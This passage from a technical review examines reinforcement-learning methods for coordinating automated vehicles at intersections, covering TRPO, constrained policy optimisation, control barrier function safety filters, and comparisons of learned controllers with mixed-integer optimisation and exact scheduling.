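| CBF | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |

The time-to-collision penalty came close to the CBF reward with its best settings but did far worse on average. The over-caution and slow learning seen in 2017 could therefore be due to the particular penalties that Mirzaei and Givargis tried. They are still right that penalties do not eliminate collisions. *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* reports that a policy trained with a strict collision penalty worked well in experiments but could not be proved collision-free.

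### How TRPO updates the policy

Training has to improve the policy using only recorded episodes. If an update changes the network too much, the new policy can perform far worse than the old one and then gather poor data for the next update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues developed TRPO to prevent this (*Trust Region Policy Optimization*, 2015).

The derivation starts from the advantage A(s, a). This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average choice. Let J be a policy's expected return. For any new policy,

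J(new) = J(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

Here new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and ρ_new(s) measures how often that policy visits s, with later visits discounted. The equation is exact, but evaluating it requires the visit frequencies of a policy that nobody has run yet. Schulman and colleagues therefore replace ρ_new with ρ_old, which they can estimate from the recorded episodes. The result is the surrogate objective, L(new).

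The surrogate is accurate for small changes to the policy but can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the old policy nearly always sends a northbound car through before an eastbound one. The recorded episodes contain few situations where the eastbound car goes first. A new policy that reverses the order would be in those situations most of the time, but the surrogate still weights them as rare.

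TRPO measures the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, it equals the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². Each update solves the problem

maximise L(new), subject to: average KL divergence between old and new ≤ δ

where the average is over the states that the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their robot experiments. With this limit, the mean of a single acceleration can move by 0.14σ in one update. If the controller has ten vehicles, and all 20 accelerations change equally, each mean can move by only 0.03σ.

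The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action. It multiplies each sum by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and averages the results to estimate the surrogate. It then calculates a direction of improvement that accounts for how quickly the KL divergence grows, and shortens the step if necessary to keep the divergence within its limit. Schulman and colleagues report that this takes only slightly more computation than an ordinary gradient.

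In Mirzaei and Givargis's larger example, the agent learned fastest over the first two epochs, until it found a way to bring every vehicle to its destination. After that, refining the policy took considerably longer.

### What the improvement bound guarantees

Schulman and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the new policy's return:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (maximum KL divergence over all states), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

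where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side equals J(old). Choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot reduce the return, and repeating this gives a sequence of policies that never get worse.

The penalty comes from the surrogate's error. In one of the proofs, the two policies run side by side so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they differ but not for later differences. When γ is close to 1, the return depends on events far into the future, so these differences have more time to add up.

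Mirzaei and Givargis use a discount factor of 0.999, which makes C equal to 4 × 0.999/0.001² times ε, or about 4 million ε. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the penalty is about 40,000ε. But no change of policy can lower the return by more than 1,000ε, because the visit frequencies in the exact equation add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000 and no advantage is larger than ε. For a step of this size, the bound is therefore weaker than the 1,000ε limit, which holds without it.

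The bound could guarantee an improvement only if the step were much smaller. The surrogate gain is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the square root of the maximum KL divergence. This maximum gain exceeds the penalty only if the divergence is below about 0.00000025, 40,000 times smaller than 0.01.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in the theory leads to "prohibitively small steps", so they replace it with a limit δ on the average KL divergence, because limiting the divergence in every state is impractical. Their theory also leaves out errors in estimating the advantages. The guarantee of steady improvement that Mirzaei and Givargis attribute to TRPO therefore holds for the idealised algorithm but not for the one they ran.

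The evidence for the practical algorithm is experimental. In Schulman and colleagues' tests, TRPO taught simulated robots to hop and walk. A closely related method that replaced the limit on KL divergence with a fixed penalty did not get them to move forward.

Even the idealised guarantee covers only expected return, so it does not rule out an increase in collisions. In the 2017 formulation, a new policy counts as an improvement if it saves more time than it loses through additional near collisions. With a collision penalty, an update can still increase crashes if other rewards rise enough to compensate.

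### Limits on expected cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues developed from TRPO, treats safety separately from the reward. The designer defines a cost, for example 1 for each collision, and a limit d on the expected discounted sum of costs in an episode. Each update solves

maximise L(new), subject to: J_C(old) + predicted change in cost ≤ d, and average KL divergence ≤ δ

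where J_C(old) is the old policy's expected cost. CPO predicts the change with a surrogate like the one for the return, using advantages calculated from costs. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no permitted update would meet it, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost.

CPO in effect computes a suitable penalty weight at each update, so the designer no longer has to guess one. In Achiam and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, unconstrained TRPO exceeded the constraint limits, while CPO stayed close to them during training and still earned rewards.

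The formal guarantee is much looser. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.999, the second term is about 141,000 times ε_C, so this bound has the same weakness as TRPO's.

A limit on expected cost also allows some collisions. With a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.001, a policy that crashes about once in a thousand episodes meets the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) tested CPO and a variant of it on three vehicles at an intersection without signals. Each collision had a cost of 50 and the limit was 5. If collisions were the only source of cost, a policy at the limit would have about one collision in ten episodes, and discounting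 would allow more. Both algorithms reduced the cost during training and kept it around this limit. A designer who wants far fewer crashes has to set a much lower limit and needs many more episodes to check that the policy meets it.

Lagrangian methods are another way to enforce such limits, and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes them as the most common approach to constrained reinforcement learning. They subtract λ × (expected cost − d) from the expected return and adjust the weight λ during training. Suppose the limit d is 0.01 collisions per episode, the current policy averages 0.03, and each update changes λ by 50 times the excess. Then λ rises by 1 per update while the collision rate stays at 0.03, and falls if the rate drops below the limit.

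This avoids the fixed weight that Ramirez and colleagues criticise, but λ takes time to adjust. Achiam and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it before then. Overshooting the limit in a simulator does no physical harm, so the delay matters mainly if a policy keeps learning on real roads.

*BAP-SRL* (2026) applies a Lagrangian method to a single automated vehicle crossing an intersection among human drivers. The method has several cost limits and adjusts their weights to prioritise the most urgent danger. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also trains a vehicle to cross an intersection under a limit on expected cost.

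### Algorithms in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent intersection controllers often use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which replaces TRPO's limit on the KL divergence with a simpler rule. PPO calculates the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain. Larger changes are still possible, and as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out, the rule does not define a formal trust region.

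Lifshits and colleagues train both their central network and the vehicles' networks with PPO. Yu and colleagues use multi-agent PPO, as do Xu and Alrifaee. In this method, a shared network evaluates the traffic situation during training while separate policies choose the actions. In Yu and colleagues' system, a roadside computer runs these policies, with different networks for left turns, right turns and driving straight on, and sends each vehicle an acceleration and a steering command.

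*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses multi-agent PPO, but its policy only chooses between "stop" and "go" for the first automated vehicle in each lane. A separate layer can change "go" to "stop" if the vehicles' choices conflict. The reward function penalises collisions and each instance of this layer overruling the policy. The 2017 stopping rule has no penalty for being overruled, so its agent can learn to rely on being stopped.

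Other projects use soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards some randomness in the agent's actions so that it keeps exploring. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses SAC and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, another algorithm for continuous actions, to control a vehicle's movement at traffic lights. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, use SAC to time the lights and distribute traffic among the lanes at an intersection with both automated and human-driven vehicles.

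## The case for combining them: learned choices inside safety constraints

A policy can operate inside safety constraints so that its mistakes cause delays but not collisions. Researchers have done this in two main ways. In one, the policy picks the crossing order and an optimiser computes each vehicle's trajectory. In the other, the policy proposes accelerations, and a safety filter checks them at every time step and corrects any that would be dangerous.

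### A learned crossing order

Hoysal G and Tallapragada (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Aided Sequential Optimization for Unsignalized Intersection Management of Robot Traffic*, use a neural network policy to choose the order in which to optimise robots' trajectories. Their method is mainly intended for warehouse robots, which arrive at random times and follow fixed lanes through a single intersection. The computation needed to optimise all the trajectories jointly grows exponentially with the number of robots, so they optimise one robot's trajectory at a time. The framework comes from Gadginmath and Tallapragada (2022), in *Data-Guided Distributed Intersection Management for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, who tuned the ordering rule by hand.

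Each robot's trip has two phases. The provisional phase begins when the robot enters the controlled area, 7 metres before the intersection in the simulations. The robot drives as far as it can, but it must always be able to stop before the intersection. If b is its strongest braking and d is the distance left, its speed v must satisfy

v² ≤ 2·b·d

The simulated robots brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and have a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, so they can stop within 0.56 metres. The limit therefore slows them only at the very end of the approach.

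Every six seconds, the controller plans the coordinated phase, in which robots cross the intersection:

1. The network gives each robot in the provisional phase a number, called its precedence index.
2. The controller looks at the first robot without a plan in each lane and picks the one with the highest index.
3. An optimiser computes the accelerations that take this robot as far as possible within a fixed time, 30 or 60 seconds. The robot may enter the intersection only after all previously planned robots on lanes that cross its own have left.
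4. The controller repeats steps 2 and 3 until every robot has a plan. If a robot cannot get across within the fixed time, that robot and all those still without a plan go back to the provisional phase until the next round.

The optimiser has no binary variables to solve for in step 3 because the order is already settled. The entry rule is stricter than one based on small conflict areas, because two robots whose lanes cross may not be in the intersection together, even if one has already passed the crossing point.

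The network has ten inputs for each robot, including its speed, priority, time since arrival, expected wait, and the number of robots behind it in its lane. Its hidden layers have four and two units, so it needs only 50 multiplications per robot, far fewer than Mirzaei and Givargis's network. All the robots share the same network, so their number can vary. Hoysal G and Tallapragada also trained a central network that takes every robot's features at once, but it performed worse, possibly because it has more parameters to learn.

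A multi-agent version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient trains the network, with the optimiser as part of the training environment. The network proposes an order, and the optimiser turns it into trajectories. The reward depends on how far the robots travel, and it falls when robots are sent back to the provisional phase. Even early in training, a bad order produces slow trajectories but no collisions.

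### Why a safe plan always exists

The safety argument rests on recursive feasibility, which means that having a safe plan now ensures that there will be one at every later planning step. Hoysal G and Tallapragada prove this for robots that meet two conditions when they enter the controlled area. A robot must be slow enough to stop before the intersection, and it must be far enough behind the robot in front. The distance between their front ends must be at least

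L + max(0, (v_f² − v_l²)/(2b))

where L is the length of the robot in front, v_l is its speed and v_f is the speed of the one following. At this distance, the follower can avoid a collision by braking as hard as possible, even if the robot in front does the same. For example, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second behind one that is 0.75 metres long and travelling at 0.5 metres per second must keep 1.25 metres between their front ends.

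The proof has two steps. First, a robot that meets both conditions can always brake fully in the provisional phase, which keeps it out of the intersection and clear of the robot in front, so the provisional problem always has a solution. Second, the robot is still outside the intersection when the next planning round begins and can wait there until the earlier robots have left, so the problem in step 3 also has a solution.

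The proof holds for any crossing order, so an untrained network is as safe as a trained one. But the proof assumes that robots meet the entry conditions. The simulator enforces the required distance between robots by delaying each arrival until there is enough room in its lane. In a warehouse or on a street, something outside the controlled area would have to do the same.

### Results in simulation and with robots

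Planning one robot at a time can miss the best combination of trajectories. To measure this loss, Hoysal G and Tallapragada solved 217 planning rounds jointly, each with up to six robots. They then solved each round one robot at a time, in every possible order, and kept the best result. The average loss rose from zero with one robot to about 2% with six.

This comparison uses the best order rather than the learned one. Hoysal G and Tallapragada compare the two orders only at rates up to 0.05 robots per lane per second, because trying every order takes too long in heavier traffic. At rates up to 0.04, simple rules did better than the network. Hoysal G and Tallapragada call the learned solutions near-optimal but have not tested this in heavy traffic, where a good order matters most.

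They compare the network with five ordering rules from the literature across a much wider range of traffic. One is first come, first served. Three others use a robot's distance from the intersection, the time it needs to get there, or a combination of the two. The fifth calculates when the robots would cross if they could ignore each other, and derives an order from those times. The nine simulated settings include steady and changing traffic, evenly and unevenly busy lanes, and robots with different priorities and top speeds.

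The objective is the distance that robots cover in a fixed time, weighted by priority. In some of these settings, the learned order improved this objective by up to 150% compared with first come, first served. The average crossing time fell by up to 60%. In traffic patterns that the network had not trained on, the learned order improved the objective by more than 30% compared with each of the five rules.

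Some of this advantage may come from the network taking each robot's priority as an input. In most of the settings, robots have different priorities, and the objective gives more weight to those with high priority. First come, first served and the rules based on distance and time do not use priority.

The network takes about 3 milliseconds to produce an order. The simplest rules take less than 0.02 milliseconds, while the rule that first solves an optimisation problem takes up to 250 milliseconds on average. In the simulations, the learned method's total computing time grew linearly with the number of robots.

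Hoysal G and Tallapragada also tested the method on small line-following robots, each 10 centimetres long. A computer tracked the robots with cameras, calculated their trajectories and sent these to them by Wi-Fi. The robots could be up to 7.5 centimetres from their planned positions, so the planner treated each one as longer than it was. In three starting arrangements of eight robots, the learned order gave shorter and more consistent crossing times than the rules did in most comparisons.

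The trial is stronger evidence that the method runs in real time than that it chooses better crossing orders. Each arrangement had only three runs per method. In simulations with the laboratory's dimensions, the network outperformed the rules only above 0.1 robots per lane per second, which was more traffic than the laboratory could sustain.

### Crossing as a job-shop problem

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Job-Shop Scheduling for Intelligent Intersection Management*, learn a more detailed order. They divide the intersection into conflict areas and schedule each one separately, so two vehicles can be in the intersection at the same time if they are in different areas.

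They base this on job-shop scheduling, a problem in which each job has to go through several machines in a given order and each machine handles one job at a time. Here, the vehicles are the jobs and the conflict areas are the machines. Unlike a half-finished product, a vehicle cannot be set aside between areas, so it blocks its current area until the next one is free. This can cause deadlock, for example when four vehicles each occupy a quarter of the intersection and wait for the quarter ahead to clear.

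The policy is a graph neural network trained with PPO. It builds the schedule step by step, each time choosing a vehicle to send through its next conflict area. It can choose only steps that respect the blocking rule, cannot lead to deadlock and do not schedule a vehicle before it arrives. As in Hoysal G and Tallapragada's method, a poor choice causes delay but no collision, provided the vehicles follow the schedule. However, Huang and colleagues leave the accelerations to a lower-level controller and assume a fixed minimum time to pass each area.

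They compared the policy with a greedy rule that schedules any permitted step as soon as it becomes available. The table shows how much more delay each method caused than the optimal schedule, for groups of ten vehicles in four layouts:

| Layout | Light traffic, learned | Light traffic, greedy | Heavy traffic, learned | Heavy traffic, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.8% | 29.2% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
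| B | 25.9% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 17.5% |
| C | 40.2% | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.3% |
| D | 14.3% | 17.9% | 20.6% | 26.1% |

The learned policy did better in all four layouts when traffic was heavy, but in only one when it was light. Hoysal G and Tallapragada found a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest using a simple rule in light traffic and switching to the learned policy when traffic gets heavier.

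The policy did much worse with larger groups. For 30 vehicles in layout A, a policy trained on groups of that size caused 82.8% more delay than the optimal schedule, almost the same as the greedy rule's 83.9%. Splitting the vehicles into smaller groups by arrival time and using the policy trained on ten vehicles reduced the extra delay to 76.1%. Producing a schedule usually took seconds, but up to 30 seconds in complex layouts, so the software would need to be much faster to control approaching traffic.

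### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter lets the policy choose accelerations directly. It checks each command against a safety condition and replaces any that fails with the closest command that meets the condition. Supervisors that override human drivers just before a collision work similarly.

Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), written h, which is negative only in unsafe states. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the theory. In its simplest form, the condition on the command is

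dh/dt ≥ −κ·h

where κ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is at least h₀·e^(−κt) after time t, so it never becomes negative. Earlier versions of the theory did not let h fall at all. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since a vehicle well inside the safe region can safely move closer to its edge.

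At each time step, the filter solves the problem

minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to: dh/dt ≥ −κ·h, and u within the vehicle's limits

where u_policy is the acceleration that the policy proposes and u is the one that the vehicle carries out. In many vehicle models, dh/dt depends linearly on u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which is an MIQP without the whole-number variables, so a computer can usually solve it quickly.

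The filter can be designed without knowing how the policy works. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, apply a quadratic program of this kind to existing controllers that they treat as black boxes. Their program can be solved directly with a formula. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine CBFs with a learned policy that controls automated vehicles approaching traffic lights. The CBFs are meant to stop these vehicles from hitting the vehicle in front or running a red light.

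### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a conflict area that another vehicle occupies. It is a distance d away, travels at speed v and can brake at up to b. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain if the car braked as hard as possible:

h = d − v²/(2b)

As the car moves, d falls at rate v and v changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v·(1 + u/b)

Putting this into the CBF condition and solving for u gives

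u ≤ b·(κ·h/v − 1)

The filter therefore applies either the policy's command or this upper limit, whichever is lower. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 12 metres to stop. The policy asks for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and κ is 1 per second:

| Distance to conflict area | h | Highest acceleration the condition allows | Acceleration applied |
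|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 28 m | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 24 m | 12 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 18 m | 6 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

At 40 metres, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 24 metres, it prevents the car from speeding up, and at 12 metres, it brakes as hard as the car can. A smaller κ would make the filter intervene earlier and brake more gently at first. With κ at 0.5, the car would already have to brake at 3 metres per second squared at 24 metres.

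The choice of h ensures that the filter never requires more braking than the car can deliver. Under full braking, u equals −b and dh/dt is zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero. If h were the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The condition would then limit the car's speed without accounting for how long the car takes to slow down.

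### Barrier conditions as rewards

A CBF can also guide training without correcting any commands on the road. Xu and Alrifaee's CBF reward, which outperformed penalties for short distances and short times to collision, works this way. At each training step, they insert the policy's commands into the barrier condition for every pair of vehicles and every road edge. The penalty for a violation grows with its size, up to a maximum of 1.

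Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a safety filter would have changed the policies' commands. They solved the filter's problem at each step and recorded the size of the correction, but let the vehicles follow the original commands. This measure, which they call the activation degree, was 1.3% for the best CBF-trained policy, 1.9% for the best time-to-collision policy and 10.0% for the best distance policy.

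A low activation degree suggests that a policy's commands are usually close to what the filter would allow. It does not guarantee safety, because the vehicles drove without the filter and nothing prevented the remaining violations. The policies in *BAP-SRL* also run without a filter, since its system of safety priorities operates only during training. *BAP-SRL* acknowledges that correcting actions offers strong guarantees, but argues that methods that do this often need prior knowledge of the environment or many rules for particular situations.

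Xu and Alrifaee are cautious about filters because of the computation they require. Whether a vehicle's acceleration is safe depends on what the vehicles around it do, so a filter may have to correct all their commands together. Fifty vehicles form 1,225 pairs, each with its own safety condition, and the filter has to finish within a single control step.

### Filters that look ahead to a stop

Later work by the same group revises both of these points. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained policies on maps of a real intersection and a real roundabout. On these training maps, policies trained with a CBF reward similar to the earlier one had 0.71 collisions per kilometre, only slightly fewer than the 0.86 for policies trained with a time-to-collision reward.

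The usual condition is weak because it restricts only the next step. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle, and the condition lets the gap shrink by at most a fifth in each step of 0.1 seconds. The car covers 1.2 metres per step, so it may keep its speed until the gap is 6 metres. But if it can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop. By the time the condition requires it to slow down, no permitted command can prevent a collision, and the quadratic program has no solution.

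Xu and colleagues solve this by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The barrier value is the smallest clearance at any point in this prediction. It generalises the braking example to many vehicles that can steer, and uses their actual rectangular shapes. A command is acceptable only if full braking from the next step would still be safe. Full braking is therefore always available as a fallback, which makes the filter recursively feasible. Hoysal G and Tallapragada make essentially the same argument about stopping before the intersection. Even without a filter, a reward based on this barrier value reduced collisions to 0.05 per kilometre on the training maps.

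To test the filters, Xu and colleagues used ten policies that they had stopped training early, so that the policies drove fast and often collided. Each filter controlled 60 one-minute simulations:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Best filter with a one-step condition | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
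| Full braking whenever a command fails the check | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Closest command that passes the check | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step at which the quadratic program had no solution. The last two filters in the table look ahead to a standstill, and both prevented all collisions. Replacing an unsafe command with the closest safe one, as Xu and colleagues propose, required far less emergency braking.

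They also address the computing load. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step. For every pair of vehicles, the filter divides between them the distance by which they may safely approach each other, giving more to the vehicle that is closing in on the other. Each vehicle can then solve its own small problem without knowing which command the other will choose. On the roundabout, the average computing time rose from 3.3 milliseconds with two vehicles to 8.0 with 50. A filter that corrected all the commands together took longer than the 100-millisecond control step with 20 or more vehicles. Xu and Alrifaee's concern about computing load therefore applies to joint filters but not to this one. The safety proof assumes that every vehicle cooperates and that messages arrive reliably and without delay.

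### Training with the filter

A policy that trains with a filter may come to depend on it, as can happen with Mirzaei and Givargis's stopping rule. Xu and colleagues discourage this by reducing the reward in proportion to how much the filter changes each command. They trained the ten unsafe policies further this way, with no collisions during training. When they tested the policies without the filter, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of commands, down from 13.7% before the extra training.

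Xu and colleagues then compared the filtered policies with 1,264 human-driven vehicles recorded at the same roundabout. In the simulation, they replaced every human driver with a controlled vehicle that arrived at the same time and followed the same route. Median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions.

Most of the saving came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating vehicle half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies did so half the time when it was 1.4 seconds away. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it lets a vehicle enter even if a circulating vehicle then has to brake, as long as both remain safe. The ride was also less comfortable. The median jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) was about four times that of the human drivers, because neither the reward nor the filter penalises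 jerk.

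## Head-to-head tests of learned control against optimisation

On problems small enough for a solver to finish, its solution can show how close a learned controller comes to the best possible one, which a win over human drivers does not. In 2017, Mirzaei and Givargis tested their TRPO policy against their own mixed-integer programs.

### The 2017 experiment

Mirzaei and Givargis used a small and a large street grid, with every trip starting and ending at an intersection. The MINLP had already failed with two vehicles on a 2-by-2 grid, so they used the MIQP as the baseline. It solved the small example but not the large one:

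| | MIQP | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, total travel time | 1.79 s | 2.43 s |
| Large grid, total travel time | No plan found | 11.2 s |
| Large grid, computing time | Stopped after about 68 hours | Not stated |
| Large grid, memory | 21 GB | 560 MB, plus 101 MB on the graphics card |

The travel times appear to be totals over all vehicles. Training episodes last at most two simulated seconds, so if the same limit applied in the final test, the total of 11.2 seconds implies at least six vehicles on the large grid.

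The number of variables helps explain why the solver struggled. Six vehicles form 15 pairs, and each pair needs four binary variables at every time step to keep the vehicles apart. Over 200 steps, that makes 12,000 binaries, compared with 800 for two vehicles. Keeping six vehicles on the streets takes another 2,400 binaries and 2,400 row and column numbers.

On the small grid, the policy's total travel time was 36% longer than the MIQP's. The gap to the shortest possible time is probably larger. The MIQP used a squared-distance objective and square clearances, so a plan faster than its 1.79 seconds may exist. The policy's vehicles also only had to come within 0.05 units of their destinations, while the MIQP's had to reach them exactly. At top speed, the last 0.05 units take about 0.06 seconds per vehicle.

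### What the solver's failure shows

After 68 hours the solver had neither found a plan for the large grid nor proved that none exists. The policy's success does not prove that one exists, because the simulator's stopping rule could halt and separate vehicles under the policy, while the MIQP had to keep them apart using only their available accelerations.

Mirzaei and Givargis plot the number of near collisions during training but give no rate for the finished policy, so it is unclear how much the 11.2-second result depends on the stopping rule. They could have checked this by testing the policy's trajectories against the MIQP's constraints. If the trajectories had passed, the solver could have used them as a starting plan to improve on.

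The comparison of computing time is also incomplete. The policy trained on only one set of trips, so its training, like the solver's run, was a search for a solution to one particular problem. The solver's 68 hours should therefore be compared with the policy's training time, which the paper does not give.

The comparison used one problem per grid and reported one result for each method. Reinforcement learning can give different results from one training run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how reliably TRPO would find a good policy. The solver's time can also vary greatly between problems of the same size.

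The comparison also lacks a simple heuristic baseline, such as a planner that takes the vehicles one at a time and routes each around those already planned. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 11.2 seconds is a good result or one that a simple method could match.

Later work shows that this omission matters. *Optimization-based Heuristic for Vehicle Dynamic Coordination in Mixed Traffic Intersections* (Faris, Zanon and Falcone, 2024) uses a heuristic without learning. It starts from one crossing order, looks for groups of vehicles that repeatedly obstruct each other, and checks whether swapping them would lower the objective value. In simulations of a single intersection, the heuristic could be a hundred times faster than solving the MIQP, with solutions close to the optimum.

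Mirzaei and Givargis report that one solver, which they do not name, failed on one large problem formulated in one way. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that conventional optimisation cannot solve problems of the size that their method can.

### Learned crossing orders against exact ones

Several later studies compare learned and exact methods only on how they choose the crossing order, and leave the accelerations to a common lower-level controller or a fixed model of vehicle motion. This makes the comparison fairer, because both methods work under the same safety rules. It also makes the problem smaller, so exact methods can solve it more often.

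*Developing a Cyber-Physical System for Real-Time Proactive Traffic Control and Management* (Potluri, 2023) compares a deep Q-network with exact dynamic programming, which builds the best sequence of vehicles from the best shorter sequences. The Q-network estimates the return from each available action, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. The six actions are letting the first waiting vehicle go from one of the four approaches, or letting the first vehicles go from two opposite approaches at once. Separate control logic holds a vehicle back until it can cross without conflict, whichever action the controller picks.

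Potluri trained the network on 1,200 simulated 75-minute periods with 4,800 vehicles per hour. The trained network caused an average delay of 39.25 seconds per vehicle, 10% more than the 35.7 seconds for dynamic programming. Dynamic programming finds the optimal plan only for the vehicles it knows about when it plans, so its delay may not be the lowest possible over a whole hour of traffic.

The network took less than 0.1 seconds per decision at every traffic level. Dynamic programming, the exact method, took less than a second at up to 4,800 vehicles per hour, but between one and five seconds at 6,800. Potluri designed it to update its decisions every second, so it falls behind in heavy traffic. In lighter traffic it is fast enough, and the network's speed does little to make up for the extra delay it causes.

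The gaps were larger for the job-shop policy of Huang and colleagues, at 14% to 28% for groups of ten vehicles in heavy traffic. They calculated the optimum with constraint programming, an exact method that uses logical deduction to narrow down the possible values of each variable. This calculation took more than eight hours for 30 vehicles at an intersection with four conflict areas, even on a more powerful computer than the one used for the policy. Training the policy took two to six hours in most cases, and about four times as long for groups of 30 as for groups of ten. Unlike the 2017 policy, the trained network can schedule new groups of vehicles, so the training time is spread over many problems.

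These percentages are not comparable with the 36% from 2017 because they measure delay instead of total travel time. Suppose a trip takes 20 seconds on an empty road and the best schedule adds 5 seconds of delay. A schedule with 20% more delay adds another second, which lengthens the 25-second trip by only 4%.

For larger groups of vehicles, the reference solution used for comparison may itself be far from optimal. *Coordinating CAV Swarms at Intersections with a Deep Learning Model* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2022) combines a neural network that proposes a crossing order with a tree search that spends 0.1 seconds trying to improve it. For 40 vehicles, the method took 0.14 seconds in total and produced an order comparable to the best one a program found in 50 days of listing possible orders.

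In 50 days, a program that lists orders can check only a tiny fraction of them. Forty vehicles can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. If they arrive in four lanes of ten and cannot overtake, about 5 × 10²¹ orders remain. At a million orders per second, the program would check roughly one in a billion of these in 50 days. The result shows that the learned method is much more efficient than listing orders, but not how far the learned method's answer is from the optimum. Branch and bound would have been a more informative comparison, because it also bounds the best possible result.

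Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each number of vehicles. Each network needed 200,000 example problems and up to 48 hours of training.

### Learned accelerations against planned trajectories

In *Real-time Cooperative Vehicle Coordination at Unsignalized Road Intersections*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to the 2017 one. They used Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), an algorithm for continuous actions, to train a central policy that chooses each vehicle's acceleration along a fixed path.

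Luo and colleagues compared their learned policy with a search for trajectories that do not overlap in space and time, and treated the search result as the shortest possible passing time. Four vehicles turned left from four directions, all starting at the same distance from the intersection. The policy's passing time was almost the same as the search's when the vehicles started more than 20 metres away, and slightly longer when they started closer. Luo and colleagues suggest that the policy becomes cautious when vehicles have little room to adjust. The policy needed 2 to 3 milliseconds of computing time on an ordinary processor, while the search took minutes.

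The policy also let 0.75 vehicles through per second, 47% more than the 0.51 achieved by a faster optimisation method. However, that method allows only one turning vehicle into the intersection at a time, while the policy can send in several together. Much of the difference probably comes from this rule, so the result is not good evidence that learning beats optimisation under equal conditions.

Safety is harder to judge because Luo and colleagues report near-optimal passing times for the trained policy but no collision rate. Training penalised each collision by 1,000 points and ended the episode, but nothing in the policy's design rules collisions out.

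The close match with the reference was also shown for only four vehicles. For an intersection with three lanes on each approach, the policy was compared with traffic lights instead. It was much faster at up to 270 vehicles per lane per hour. At 360 and above, the version that handles one vehicle per lane at a time performed poorly, because each batch has to wait for the previous one to clear the intersection. Larger batches helped, but even at a single-lane intersection, training time rose from half an hour with one vehicle per lane to three hours with three.

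### Multi-discount Q-learning against a linear program

*Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (Gunarathna, Karunasekara and colleagues, 2022) compares learned and optimised driving under the same schedule. A coordinator first gives each vehicle a time to enter the intersection, using a rule that tends to send vehicles from the same road through in groups. In one version, a learned policy in each vehicle then controls its approach, aiming to arrive at that time and at high speed without hitting the vehicle in front. In the other, a linear program computes the whole approach in advance. The linear program has no binary variables because the coordinator has already fixed the order, so the comparison does not test learned control against mixed-integer optimisation.

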